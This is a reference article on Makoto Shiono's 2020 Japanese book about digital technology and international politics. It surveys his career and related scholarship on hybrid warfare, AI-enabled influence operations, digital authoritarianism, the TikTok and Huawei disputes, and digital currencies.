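# Makoto Shiono's "Digital Technology and the Dynamics of International Politics"

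## The book, its author and its readers

*Digital Technology and the Dynamics of International Politics* is a Japanese-language book on technology and world affairs by Makoto Shiono, a management consultant and investor. NewsPicks Publishing, the book arm of a Japanese business news service, released it in October 2020 under the title *デジタルテクノロジーと国際政治の力学*. The print edition has 225 pages and cost 2,200 yen. The e-book came out on 9 October 2020.

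The publisher aimed the book at business people in a globally connected world and called its subject their new "basic education". It argued that world affairs are hard to understand without understanding digital technology, and that it is no longer possible to forecast the future of industry or digital technology without watching world affairs. The second claim is stronger and matters more to companies, because a firm planning a phone network or a consumer app needs to know whether a foreign government will let it operate. The publisher's first example was the question of why the United States was driving out Huawei and TikTok. For the e-book, the publisher made a broader promise to explain the "essence" of current events that the news does not reveal, using the joint history of politics, technology and business. The National Diet Library, Japan's national library, files the book under international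 politics and information technology and marks it for a general audience.

The book has five chapters:

1. The modern history of digital technology
2. Hybrid warfare and cyberattacks
3. Digital technology and authoritarian states
4. The day states envy platform companies
5. Digital currency and the state

Translated more literally, the last title pairs digital currency with the "attack and defence" (*kōbō*) of states. The second title refers to hybrid warfare, which combines military force with cyberattacks, disinformation, economic pressure and other non-military means. None of the five titles mentions artificial intelligence. Shiono's best-known themes of recent years, such as generative AI as a source of national power, come from articles and a 2025 report that he wrote after the book.

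Three terms recur in discussions of the subject. *Geoeconomics* is a state's use of economic means, such as trade, technology and investment, for strategic ends, and also the study of that use. For example, a government might stop a rival country's companies from buying advanced chips. A *platform company* runs an online service that connects many users and businesses, and sets the rules they follow, as an app store's owner does for app developers. Japanese writers call such a firm a "platformer", the word used in the title of Shiono's fourth chapter. *National power* is a state's ability to get what it wants from other states, by force, money, technology, rules or attraction.

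### Shiono's career

Shiono took a degree in political science at Keio University in Tokyo, in a research group on American politics under Fumiaki Kubo, and then a master's in law at Washington University in St. Louis, according to *Makoto Shiono*, a profile from the Institute of Geoeconomics, the Tokyo research institute where he now heads a group. IGPI's *Appointment of Makoto Shiono as CEO* (2025) credits him with 20 years in private equity, the business of buying stakes in mostly unlisted companies.

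IGPI, or Industrial Growth Platform, Inc., is the Tokyo firm at the centre of that career. According to the World Economic Forum's *Industrial Growth Platform (IGPI)*, it advises companies on strategy and mergers, sends its own people to help manage them, and invests its own money. IGPI's *Corporate summary* dates the firm to April 2007 and puts its staff at about 220 professionals. IGPI's sister companies include several regional bus operators, a steamship line and the airport at Nanki-Shirahama, a resort area south of Osaka.

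When the book came out, Shiono was a partner and managing director at IGPI. The firm was getting a new chief executive that same autumn, Takashi Muraoka. In IGPI (2020), he explained that the founder, Kazuhiko Toyama, had never been its sole owner, and that 17 partners jointly owned and ran it. Muraoka also restated the diagnosis on which the partners had founded the firm. Japan had plenty of money and technology, and well-developed methods of strategy, but its companies kept losing ground in world markets because they lacked management. In this view, reversing Japan's decline depends more on fixing its companies than its ministries.

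Shiono's other post in 2020, at JBIC IG Partners, brought him closer to the state. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a government-owned bank that finances Japanese business abroad, set up the company with IGPI on 30 June 2017. JBIC (2017) announced that the bank would hold 51% and IGPI 49%, that the company would advise on overseas investment funds, and that Shiono would be its chief investment officer. The author note that accompanied the book said he was investing in companies in Europe and Russia and studying how governments in various countries were dealing with digital technology. By 2026, IGPI's *MBA留学生と考えるキャリア論*, the notice for a careers seminar, described the investments in Russia and Europe as past work that he had overseen while at JBIC IG Partners. It also said he had created NordicNinja, a venture capital fund for start-ups in the Nordic and Baltic countries.

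NordicNinja influenced how Shiono talks about Japan. In IGPI's *Building a Startup Ecosystem for Japan*, a conversation with the JBIC executive Makoto Uchida, Uchida said that European founders look to the world market from the first day because their own countries are small. Shiono added that Japanese founders start at home because the home market has been big and uniform enough to sustain them, and that a product designed for 130 million Japanese turns out very different from one designed for customers picked from 6 billion people worldwide. He now sits on the committee that JBIC formed in October 2024 to choose start-ups in which to invest its own money. JBIC plans to invest 20 billion yen in at least ten companies over three years.

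Shiono's involvement with AI began before the book. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's academic association for AI, started an ethics committee in 2014, as its chair recalled in Matsuo (2017). JSAI (2016) lists nine members: six academics, a science fiction novelist, a science writer, and Shiono from IGPI. The committee worried that, with AI in fashion, people outside the field might rush out something like "three laws of AI" without much thought, and that the subject might become a handy tool for politics or marketing. It responded with a code of conduct for researchers themselves.

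That code became JSAI's *Ethical Guidelines* (2017), which Shiono helped to draft. The preamble asks AI researchers to act on their own conscience and to "listen attentively to the diverse views of society". One of the nine articles asks AI itself to abide by the guidelines. A speaker at a JSAI discussion later in 2017 called this article unique compared with foreign guidelines such as the 23 Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had released that January. The speaker also described the Japanese guidelines as mostly about the ethics of research and researchers. Shiono therefore had an early part in writing rules for AI, though the book is about states.

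He has also advised the Japanese government. The later version of the Institute of Geoeconomics' profile, *Makoto Shiono*, lists his service on the planning committee of the Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, a working group for national strategy on technical standards, and another working group on green innovation projects. The earlier version lists him on a working group of the Digital Market Competition Council, a government body that deals with competition in online markets. In 2022 he was vice chair of the innovation strategy committee at Keizai Doyukai, an association of corporate executives.

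Shiono is director of management and head of the emerging technologies group at the Institute of Geoeconomics, part of the International House of Japan in Tokyo. He is also chief executive of IGPI, a post he has held since 17 December 2025. His earliest article on the institute's list is from September 2023, almost three years after the book.

### A consultant's vantage

Yoshinobu Yamamoto, an emeritus professor at Aoyama Gakuin University, covers nearly the same subject in *先端技術と国際関係* ("Advanced technology and international relations", 2024). The paper aims to examine the past relationship between technology and states, the current problems, and what to expect next. It starts from the rivalry between the United States and China in AI, 5G, quantum computing, electric vehicles, undersea cables and space. In the first footnote, Yamamoto notes that the literature on that rivalry is very large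 and refers readers to work by others, including a Japanese collection published in the same year as Shiono's book.

Both writers think history matters, and Shiono too opens with a historical chapter, but they want answers for different purposes. A scholar looks for an explanation that holds across many cases, with footnotes so that other scholars can check it. A consultant is helping a particular board make a decision, often soon and with incomplete information, and an explanation that is right on average may be of little use if the company has a factory in the wrong country. In *Top message*, the statement on IGPI's website, Shiono says the firm aims to find "unique, context-specific answers for each business" and contrasts this with standard consulting frameworks.

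This background has advantages. Anyone who invests in companies in Russia has to judge the Russian government as well as the company, and loses money if that judgment is wrong. Few professors of international relations are tested that way. Shiono had also worked for years with a state bank, so he had seen from the inside how a government uses investment.

Shiono's position as a consultant has two drawbacks. Much of what a consultant knows is confidential, so readers have to take it on trust. He also has a commercial interest in the book's argument. IGPI advises companies on a world in which, as he writes in the same message, boards now routinely discuss everything from AI to geopolitics, and a book that tells executives they cannot forecast their industry without watching world affairs is good for that business. The claim could still be true, but readers have reason to want support for it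 from people who do not sell advice, and agreement among executives does not provide that. In September 2026, for instance, *地政学なき経営は淘汰される！* ("Management without geopolitics will be weeded out"; Yamada, 2026) brought Shiono together with Takeshi Niinami, the former chairman of the drinks group Suntory Holdings. Niinami argued that chief executives must now begin their strategy from geopolitics, whereas management theory used to begin with growth plans and competitors and add political risk later. His argument is very close to the publisher's pitch of 2020, and although he is an experienced manager, he shares Shiono's business perspective.

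Shiono now leads the technology group at the Institute of Geoeconomics while running a consultancy. Two of the institute's other group leaders are professors. Kazuto Suzuki, who directs the institute and leads its economic security group, teaches at the University of Tokyo, and Yuichi Hosoya, who leads the group on Europe and the Americas, teaches at Keio University. Unlike the book, Shiono's articles for the institute reach policy readers under a research body's name.

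### Reception

Web searches turn up no substantial review of the book and no reader ratings. The National Diet Library holds a copy, but Japanese publishers must deposit their books there, so this doesn't show how widely the book is read.

All the evidence about business readers comes from NewsPicks and Shiono. NewsPicks chose them as the book's market, and Shiono has continued to address them. He hosts a podcast for IGPI, with episodes on topics from failed mergers to the ten global risks facing Japanese companies in 2026, and in May 2026 he was due to lecture to future business school students on what a foreign MBA means "in the age of AI and geopolitics". This shows lasting demand for Shiono and his theme, but it is unknown how many people bought the book or changed a decision after reading it.

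Shiono has written other books, on business, law and AI, but the Institute of Geoeconomics lists only this one under his publications. The institute evidently regards it as the book that best supports his expertise in technology and international politics. This is only a small sign of the book's standing among policy readers, since it comes from his employer's profile page and not from a reader.

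Shiono's later appointments do not show that the book had influence either. By October 2020 he was a partner at IGPI, had been chief investment officer of a company majority-owned by a state bank for more than three years, and had helped write the AI society's guidelines. That career could have led to a research post, a seat on a government committee or the top job at IGPI without the book. The institute gives no dates for most of the committee work, and some of it may predate the book.

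## How states use digital technology against rivals and citizens

Shiono's second chapter is about hybrid warfare and cyberattacks, and his third is about digital technology and authoritarian states. The National Diet Library's record lists the chapters' titles but not their arguments, and its copy of the publisher's summary breaks off after the words "through social media". Shiono discussed influence operations, one of the tools of hybrid warfare, in a 2024 article. He wrote it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the arrival of ChatGPT, so his views in 2020 may have been different.

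The Japan Institute of International Affairs in Tokyo discussed the same themes the year Shiono's book appeared. In *技術争覇時代の日本の選択* ("Japan's choices in an age of technological rivalry"), the institute (2020) noted reports that authoritarian governments were using speech technology and machine translation to steer opinion, and face recognition to watch and repress their citizens. Foreign buyers of these tools were reportedly doing the same.

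### Hybrid warfare and cyberattacks

Mixing regular and irregular fighting is an ancient practice. Hirose (2021), in *Hybrid War*, dates the global alarm about hybrid warfare to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. The newer elements are cyberattacks, information warfare and propaganda, which she considers extremely hard to counter. In Crimea, Russia combined regular troops with militias, local residents and criminal groups. Yu Koizumi (2021), in *新テクノロジーと安全保障の将来像* ("New technologies and the future of security"), explains that this mix made the situation ambiguous, and Russia completed the annexation before Ukraine or other countries could respond adequately.

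Cyberattacks can also intimidate the public. Ushiwaka (2026), in *認知戦における「修正ナラティブ」と政府信頼性* ("Corrective narratives and government credibility in cognitive warfare"), notes that just before the 2022 invasion, hackers posted a threat on Ukrainian government websites, telling readers that their personal information was now public and that they should fear the worst.

The list of hybrid methods has grown so long that almost any unfriendly act by a rival could count as hybrid warfare. Kawashima (2025), in *ハイブリッド戦における工作手段の分類と特徴* ("Classification and features of the tools of hybrid warfare"), sorts 40 methods taken from a European research centre into 13 groups. Some researchers also argue that democracies use the same methods.

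Recent attacks on Japan show how hard it can be to tell who is responsible. Maximilian Takuma Yamamoto (2026), in *サイバー攻撃と複合的脅威* ("Cyberattacks and compound threats"), describes a large denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops responding, by the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) in October 2024. Around the new year, more denial-of-service attacks hit banks and other critical infrastructure, but nobody claimed responsibility and public information does not identify the attackers. In 2025, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, stopped work at the brewer Asahi and the office supplier Askul. Yamamoto warns that calling all of these "cyberattacks" can cause needless anxiety and give a false picture, because the attackers' aims and methods differ so much. The differences matter to Shiono's business readers, since a company can at least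 negotiate with a gang that wants money.

### Shiono on influence operations

An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort to change what people in another country believe or how they act. Shiono wrote about such operations in March 2024 in *生成AI時代の日本国内でのインフルエンス・オペレーション（影響力工作）*. The *Japan Times* published an English version that April, and the Institute of Geoeconomics carries it as *How to deal with influence operations in the era of generative AI*. The Japanese title refers to operations inside Japan, and Shiono starts with a colleague's point that distorted information can originate at home as well as abroad.

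Shiono's examples include governments, a company and individual social media users. His main example of a foreign state is Russia, which used social media to try to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, was accused of collecting the data of millions of Facebook users without consent before that election and the Brexit referendum. Venezuela's state media aired videos of AI-generated presenters from a nonexistent English-language news channel. In Japan, some social media users spread false stories, for instance about Ukraine, because views can earn money. Others posted wrong translations of foreign news, perhaps by accident. Only the Russian case is clearly an influence operation. Grouping these cases makes sense when asking how easily an audience can be misled, but a government also needs to know whether it is facing a foreign agency or a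 local user seeking advertising money.

Shiono compares online influence operations to internet marketing. An operator sorts people by their personal data and shows each group the message most likely to sway it, such as an appeal to swing voters or a frightening story for a discontented minority. He links Russian practice to the theory of reflexive control, in which a state feeds an opponent information so that the opponent freely makes the decision the state wants. His example is Russia signalling that the war in Ukraine could end while trying to keep the land it had occupied.

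Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, can turn out fake text and video around the clock for less than people would cost. It can also hold any number of personalised conversations. In December 2023, a Democratic candidate for the US Congress used an AI bot instead of volunteers to phone voters.

AI could also be more convincing than older automated accounts. Shiono cites a University of Notre Dame experiment in which people discussed politics with humans and AI bots on the social network Mastodon. After each of three four-day rounds, the participants had to say which accounts were bots, and they were wrong 58% of the time. In the Japanese version, Shiono writes that they mistook AI for a human 58% of the time. That claim is narrower and more alarming, because a wrong answer could also mean mistaking a human for a bot.

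Shiono adds that AI-made material need not be false. When Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison, his party used AI to turn text he had written into a recording that imitated his voice.

Shiono explains how fake videos can reach voters, starting with two features of social media. In an echo chamber, users follow people who think as they do and so keep hearing the same views. In a filter bubble, the service's algorithm learns what a user likes and selects more of it. He expects fake videos to appear on services with many young users, such as TikTok. Television can then spread them further, because Japanese tabloid shows sometimes present anonymous posts as the voice of the internet. In the survey he cites, 87.6% of respondents got news from commercial television at least a few times a week, and 74.6% got it from the internet that often.

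The same survey found that 52.9% of people did not care about the source of the news they read online. Shiono infers that they may give a personal blog as much weight as investigative reporting. That is possible, but the figure does not establish it, because someone who never checks sources may still read only a few familiar news sites.

Shiono fears that people might absorb falsehoods in their echo chambers or conclude that no information can be trusted. Either outcome would weaken trust in the government, and foreign states could then target people who had lost that trust.

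### Evidence of reach and effect

Shiono's claim about cost has held up well. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had started using generative AI. The site was DCWeekly.org, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and the researchers examined nearly 23,000 of its articles from before and after the change. Output doubled, and the articles remained as persuasive as before. This is better evidence than a laboratory test because the operation was real. But doubling output does not necessarily double readership, and the result does not show that anyone voted differently.

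A newer experiment found AI less convincing than the Notre Dame one did. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared online discussions written by humans with AI imitations, and failed to identify the human one in 39% of cases. Many found the AI versions too polite and formal, and lacking in slang and personal stories. The two error rates are not directly comparable, because the Notre Dame experiment asked about single accounts and this one asked about whole conversations. Both also used older models, and today's are probably harder to spot.

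Shiono notes that fake videos circulated before Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024 and that a private group, the Taiwan FactCheck Center, detected and analysed them. This example needs more qualification. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, and with people in India who make such material, found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an effect. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks. They aimed to persuade, and fact-checkers have little to correct in an openly artificial video that makes an argument.

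For Japan, the most relevant research is about Okinawa, the island prefecture that hosts most of the US forces in the country. In *影響工作を巡る懸念* ("Concerns over influence operations"), Arild Bergh (2025) of Norway's defence research institute examined how the likely targets there see Chinese influence operations. He concluded that earlier research and public opinion tended to overestimate the operations' local effect. He recommends studying the local context, the groups an operation targets and where its stories came from. Foreign accounts may be repeating complaints Okinawans already have rather than creating them.

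Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, became a target in 2025. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in February 2026, that it had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi*, the user had asked in mid-October for a plan to discredit her, including by criticizing her position on immigration. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help.

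The case supports Shiono's warning that Japan would be a target, but people still did much of the work. Taiwan News reported that the wider campaign, which also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad, involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Those numbers measure effort, and the campaign may not have changed voters' opinion of Takaichi at all. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong way to measure Chinese operations, because these operations combine online manipulation with offline coercion. That is convincing for dissidents, who suffer from a threat however few people see it. It is less convincing for an attempt to turn Japanese voters against a politician, which fails unless voters see it and change their minds.

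### Defences

Shiono proposes that the government regulate the use of AI in political activities, that platform companies monitor false information, and that non-profit organisations do more fact-checking. Above all, he wants Japanese people to become better at judging information. He acknowledges that rules against falsehoods have to be balanced with freedom of expression, but does not say how.

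Two of Shiono's four defences, platform monitoring and fact-checking, depend on the material being false. Ichida (2024), in *Challenges in Measures against Digital Influence Operations*, argues that China, Russia and Iran mainly aim to widen existing divisions and distrust, and that disinformation on large platforms is only one way to do it. If so, these two defences miss much of the problem. Shiono's own example of Imran Khan's recording also suggests this. So does his fear of a public that believes nothing, since such people would have no reason to believe a fact-checker either.

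Shiono's emphasis on the public's judgment fits better with later thinking. In *Conventional disinformation countermeasures in Western countries likely to be re-evaluated* (2025), the Japan Institute of International Affairs expected a shift from refuting false stories after they spread ("debunking") to preparing people beforehand ("prebunking"). Japan has moved slowly in that direction. In May 2026 it passed a law to create a National Intelligence Council and a National Intelligence Bureau, but Ushiwaka finds that the practical work leans towards fact-checking falsehoods after they have spread.

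Shiono's list does not include AI developers. OpenAI's refusal in the Takaichi case was a defence of this kind, though the operation apparently continued without ChatGPT.

### Surveillance, censorship and authoritarian rule

Suguru Osawa (2024), in *デジタル技術が促進する新たな「たたかい」* ("The new 'struggle' that digital technology promotes"), explains how the same technology can keep a government in power at home. Authoritarian rulers, who do not expect to hand over power after losing an election, have three ways of staying in office. They can remove opponents (repression), give people benefits to keep them loyal (co-optation), and persuade people to support the government willingly (legitimation). Osawa defines digital authoritarianism as the use of digital technology in all three.

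Surveillance helps a government find its opponents, and shutting down the internet makes it harder for them to organise. Surveillance can also suppress dissent without arrests, because people who think they are being watched keep quiet. The Hoover Institution's 2025 event page *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* describes such a climate of fear and self-censorship in China. Censorship helps legitimise a government by hiding criticism while the government praises itself.

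Osawa's example of a system that does several of these jobs is China's so-called social credit scores, which turn facts about a person into a rating. People who misbehave face threats, those who behave well receive rewards, and some people who could not get credit before gained access to it. Supporters may also see the convenience as proof that the government works. Osawa adds that more than two million people reportedly post comments online that favour the Communist Party. He cites a study by Gary King and colleagues whose title describes the purpose as "strategic distraction, not engaged argument", so much of the posting may change the subject rather than persuade anyone.

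Osawa nevertheless writes that digital technology's concrete effect on authoritarian rule and the international order is still unclear. This seems slightly at odds with his statement elsewhere that it has made such rule smoother and more effective. The two are compatible if the tools work but cannot make up for other weaknesses. Sanctions have left Russia with less money to buy loyalty, and its government's survival depends on keeping the army and police on its side. In China, an ageing population and a slower economy have reduced the benefits the state can offer and weakened its claim to good performance. Digital technology can also help a government's enemies, as when people abroad used social media to condemn the invasion of Ukraine and sent Ukraine cryptocurrency. China filters its internet with the Great Firewall, and Russia has expelled independent media, partly in response to that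 danger.

Osawa uses these weaknesses at home to explain hybrid warfare abroad. It costs less than fighting, and a government can make itself look better to its own people by attacking Western dominance. Shiono writes little about motive, so this adds to his account without contradicting it. Osawa agrees that open societies are vulnerable to influence operations, but he traces the loss of trust in democratic governments to repeated crises, including the financial crisis and the pandemic. In his account, false information is at most one cause of the distrust that Shiono fears.

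Osawa is also wary of dividing the world into democracies and autocracies. The United States has long worked with authoritarian governments when doing so served its interests, and he thinks a division that is too abstract could create needless conflict. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Shiono's article, because his examples of AI in politics include an American candidate and a Pakistani opposition party as well as Venezuela's state media.

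### Koizumi on the limits of technology

Koizumi, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, was writing about war in general, three years before Shiono's article. He expected new technology to transform the battlefield, with longer ranges, faster decisions and fewer humans involved. He also predicted that bots that answer like people, and fake video that nobody could tell from reality, would intensify information warfare. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to Shiono's claims about cheap and realistic AI material.

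Koizumi doubts that a better weapon leads to a better result. Richard Gatling hoped that his machine gun would shrink armies and so reduce deaths, and European powers once believed that bombing from the air would save lives. Both were wrong. The side with worse technology copies the better weapon, finds a way to block it or avoids a direct fight, as Spanish guerrillas did against Napoleon. This suggests that cheaper propaganda will not make influence operations correspondingly more effective, because voters, platforms and governments adapt too. Propaganda could still do harm in the meantime, since an election could take place before they adapt.

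Koizumi also argues that technology alone does not change the nature of war. Napoleon mobilised at most 7% of the French population, a share Prussia had already reached under Frederick the Great. War changed because ordinary French people now saw the country's danger as their own and fought willingly. Koizumi sees modern Russia as a similar case. Its economy and science were in decline when he wrote, but the United States treated it as a major rival because of political decisions such as its interventions in Ukraine and Syria. The publisher's claim that world affairs are hard to understand without digital technology is consistent with this, but an executive who had studied only Russia's technology would have underestimated the risk of investing there.

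## How states contend with platform companies and private money

The National Diet Library's record gives only the titles of Shiono's fourth chapter, "The day states envy platform companies", and his fifth, on digital currency. Five years later, Shiono wrote about the relationship between a government and platform companies in an article on Donald Trump and the heads of American technology firms.

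### What each side holds

Data is one of at least three things platform companies have that a government might envy. The economist Kazumasa Iwata, in *データ経済における政策課題* ("Policy issues in the data economy"), explains that one user's use of data leaves just as much for others. A government that obtained a copy could therefore use it without taking anything away from the company. Iwata also explains that the value of data is hard to measure because people usually hand it over in return for a free service.

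Platform companies also have daily contact with the public and control the rules for it. Takahisa Kawaguchi (2024), in *民主主義国家とデジタルプラットフォーム規制* ("Democracies and digital platform regulation"), calls social media and messaging apps infrastructure that modern democracy cannot do without. Yet most countries regulate them less strictly than electricity or finance, and have left the companies to deal with problems themselves. Just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Meta, which owns Facebook, temporarily allowed posts such as "Death to Putin" that its rules had forbidden. It moved back towards the old rules after criticism from inside and outside the company.

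Some platform companies also handle payments, so they know what people buy and can refuse to serve them.

Governments can constrain platform companies through law, control over market access and, as a last resort, force. In November 2020, a month after the book came out, Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. Both cases count against a strong version of the political scientist Ian Bremmer's argument, in GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, that technology companies are ending nearly 400 years in which states were the main drivers of world affairs.

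A government has much less power over a company based abroad, especially if its own country relies on the company's services. *アメリカの風* ("Winds of America", 2026), a column in a Japanese magazine on overseas investment, reports a warning from Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral AI, that Europe imports 80% of its digital services from the United States, and that its armed forces, finance and flow of information would stop if the White House ordered American companies to cut them off. Mensch has an interest in saying this because his company sells a European alternative. But the possibility matters because the home government would then be using a platform company's power as its own.

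### Huawei and TikTok

Huawei makes phones and the equipment that runs phone networks. TikTok is a video app that the Beijing company ByteDance built. American officials feared that China's government could use either for spying and could also use TikTok's recommendation algorithm to influence what Americans see.

Ivan Danilin, in *米中テック戦争* ("The US–China tech war"), dates the start of the "tech war" to 2019, when Trump imposed the first systematic sanctions on the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE to stop the further spread of Chinese 5G technology and standards. The Commerce Department required American companies to get a licence before selling technology to Huawei, and in 2020 it extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made with American tools. By October 2020 Huawei was losing important suppliers. Congress later paid small, mostly rural phone companies to remove Huawei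 equipment, and in November 2022 the communications regulator stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale. These measures kept Huawei out of American networks but did not destroy the company, which released a phone with an advanced chip made in China in August 2023.

TikTok's position in October 2020 was less clear than the publisher implied by asking why the United States was driving it out. In August, Trump had banned dealings with ByteDance in one order and required it to sell TikTok's American business in another. A federal judge blocked the removal of TikTok from app stores in late September, less than two weeks before Shiono's e-book came out. Trump had also endorsed a deal with Oracle and Walmart, which the companies never completed. Joe Biden withdrew the ban in June 2021.

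Congress then passed two laws restricting TikTok, which the Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) describes. The first, in December 2022, barred the app from federal devices. The second, in 2024, made it illegal to distribute or host TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The sale had to ensure that no foreign adversary controlled the app and that its American business had no operational relationship with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

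The Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law in January 2025, but Trump chose not to enforce it. His attorney general, Pam Bondi, assured companies that they could keep serving TikTok. The Justice Department wrote to Apple that it had broken no law, and irrevocably gave up any claims against it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, objected that the legal theory behind these assurances would let a president nullify Congress's powers over foreign affairs whenever they were inconvenient. By then the dispute was as much between the president and Congress as between a state and a company. Trump also valued TikTok. About 200 million Americans use it, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, and he has credited it with helping him win the 2024 election.

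Under a deal ByteDance completed in January 2026, a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, now runs the American app. ByteDance owns 19.9% of it, just under the 20% at which the 2024 law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, together hold 45%. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) noted that the arrangement looks a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

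Critics doubt that the separation is real. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, says ByteDance keeps control of the source code and may still be able to manipulate what users see (FDD, 2026). Investors in rival companies sued in March 2026, and a whistleblower approached their lawyers about two weeks later. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a filing in that case, alleges that the deal let ByteDance and the American business continue a deep "operational relationship", which the 2024 law forbids. Even Senator Markey, who had called the law rushed and shortsighted, complained in a May letter that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

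The Justice Department had to decide whether the older law still kept TikTok off government devices. That law covers apps from "an entity owned by ByteDance", and ByteDance still owns a fifth of the venture. In July 2026 the department concluded that "owned" means controlled. It argued that nobody would say an ordinary shareholder owns Meta, that the 2024 law allows stakes below 20%, and that a minority shareholder could not overturn the board's data protection rules. It acknowledged that comparing the two laws could also support the opposite reading, since Congress included an exception for a sale in only one. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the conclusion in its headline as "'Owned' No Longer Means 'Owned'".

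The opinion's reading of "owned" is defensible, but its evidence that ByteDance no longer develops the app is weaker. That evidence comes from a letter by the venture's own chief lawyer, who wrote that the venture was retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Retraining can change which videos an algorithm recommends while leaving much of ByteDance's code in place. A supplier of code can also have influence without board votes.

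The White House accepted the opinion. In a one-paragraph memo of 10 August, *Rescission of M-23-13*, Vought (2026) told agencies that "TikTok may be used on government devices." Later that month TikTok and ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million to settle allegations that they had violated a children's privacy law, as Viviani (2026) reported in *TikTok, ByteDance reach $400 million settlement with US Justice Dept*. An American owner could have faced the same allegations. Six years after the first order, TikTok still operated in the United States. The government had used the threat of a ban to move most of the ownership to other investors, but ByteDance kept a stake and, if the critics are right, the code.

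### Libra and the digital yuan

In June 2019 a group of companies led by Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra. According to NLI Research Institute, a Japanese economic research firm, people would buy Libra from resellers with dollars, yen or other national money. The non-profit Libra Association would put that money into major currencies and government bonds, so that Libra would hold its value better than Bitcoin. Facebook had about 3 billion users who might adopt it, far more than any existing cryptocurrency had.

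The US Congress summoned Facebook's executives over Libra, the company's planned digital currency, and in October 2019 the G20 group of large economies warned that such currencies could become a systemic risk, meaning their failure could spread through the financial system. Regulators wanted to know who would supervise Libra, whether its governance was sound and how it would affect banks and markets, and good rules might have answered those concerns.

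Seiichi Nakajo (2021) argued in *「未来の通貨」はリブラか中銀デジタル通貨か* ("Is the currency of the future Libra or central bank digital currency?") that rules were not enough. A prepaid card or payment app only moves existing yen in a new way, whereas Libra would have been a new currency from a private issuer. He saw this as a threat to monetary sovereignty, a state's right to control its money. The danger is clearest in a country with high inflation, where the central bank's interest rates would matter less to people if they moved their savings into Libra.

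Facebook's group made concessions in April 2020. A briefing for Japan's Cabinet Office (2020) lists three main changes: tying each coin to a single currency (in effect, a dollar peg), strengthening checks against money laundering, and dropping the plan to move later to a blockchain that anyone could help run. A dollar-pegged coin was less of a rival to the dollar, but it could still have displaced weaker currencies. The project's backers renamed it Diem in December 2020 and sold its assets in early 2022, after American regulators had made clear that it could not go ahead. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had promised Congress not to launch Libra without the regulators' approval, so they could stop it by withholding that approval.

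China's answer was the digital yuan, a central bank digital currency (digital money that a central bank issues as its own liability). China's central bank had been working on it since 2014, so Libra was not the original reason. But Yajima and Suzuki (2019), in *中央銀行デジタル通貨の動向* ("Trends in central bank digital currencies"), report that Zhou Xiaochuan, the bank's former governor, called Libra a threat to national currencies in July 2019 and named the digital yuan as one response. The next month another official said publicly that Libra would process 1,000 transactions a second, while the digital yuan had to handle 300,000. Daiwa Institute of Research (2021) infers from such remarks that Libra put pressure on China to move faster. People had already used cryptocurrency to evade China's limits on sending money abroad, and Facebook's planned mix of currencies left out the yuan.

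The first large public trial took place in Shenzhen in October 2020, the month Shiono's book came out. That month Hiromi Yamaoka, a former head of the Bank of Japan's payments department, prepared a Cabinet Office briefing called *国際政治経済とデジタル通貨* ("International political economy and digital currency"), which covered Libra, the American and Chinese platform companies and central bank money. Japanese officials were therefore already discussing the subject of Shiono's fifth chapter.

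The digital yuan has lasted longer than Libra but has not had the effect many people expected. Chinese shoppers already paid by phone through Alipay and WeChat Pay, both run by private platform companies, and had little reason to switch. In January 2026 China began to let digital yuan wallets earn interest, which makes it less like cash and more like a bank deposit. The digital yuan has not come close to replacing the dollar in international payments.

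The United States has instead welcomed private digital dollars. In January 2025 Trump forbade federal agencies to create a central bank digital currency. In July he signed the GENIUS Act, which licenses private companies to issue stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency, if they back each dollar token with a dollar of safe assets. The act requires a listed company whose main business is not finance to get the unanimous consent of a committee of financial officials before issuing one. Meta would therefore still need the government's permission to issue a new Libra.

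### Shiono on Trump and the technology companies

Most of Shiono's *Trump and America's tech giants* (The Japan Times, 1 October 2025) describes how Trump and the technology companies moved from open conflict to cooperation. Its subtitle raises the question of whether their relationship is "coexistence or collaboration". During Trump's first term, the government sued Google and Meta over monopoly power. Trump also tried to limit platforms' freedom to remove posts, and Facebook and Twitter suspended his accounts in January 2021. The heads of Google, Amazon, Meta and Tesla attended his second inauguration. By then, Elon Musk had bought Twitter and restored Trump's account, and Meta had ended its fact-checking programme.

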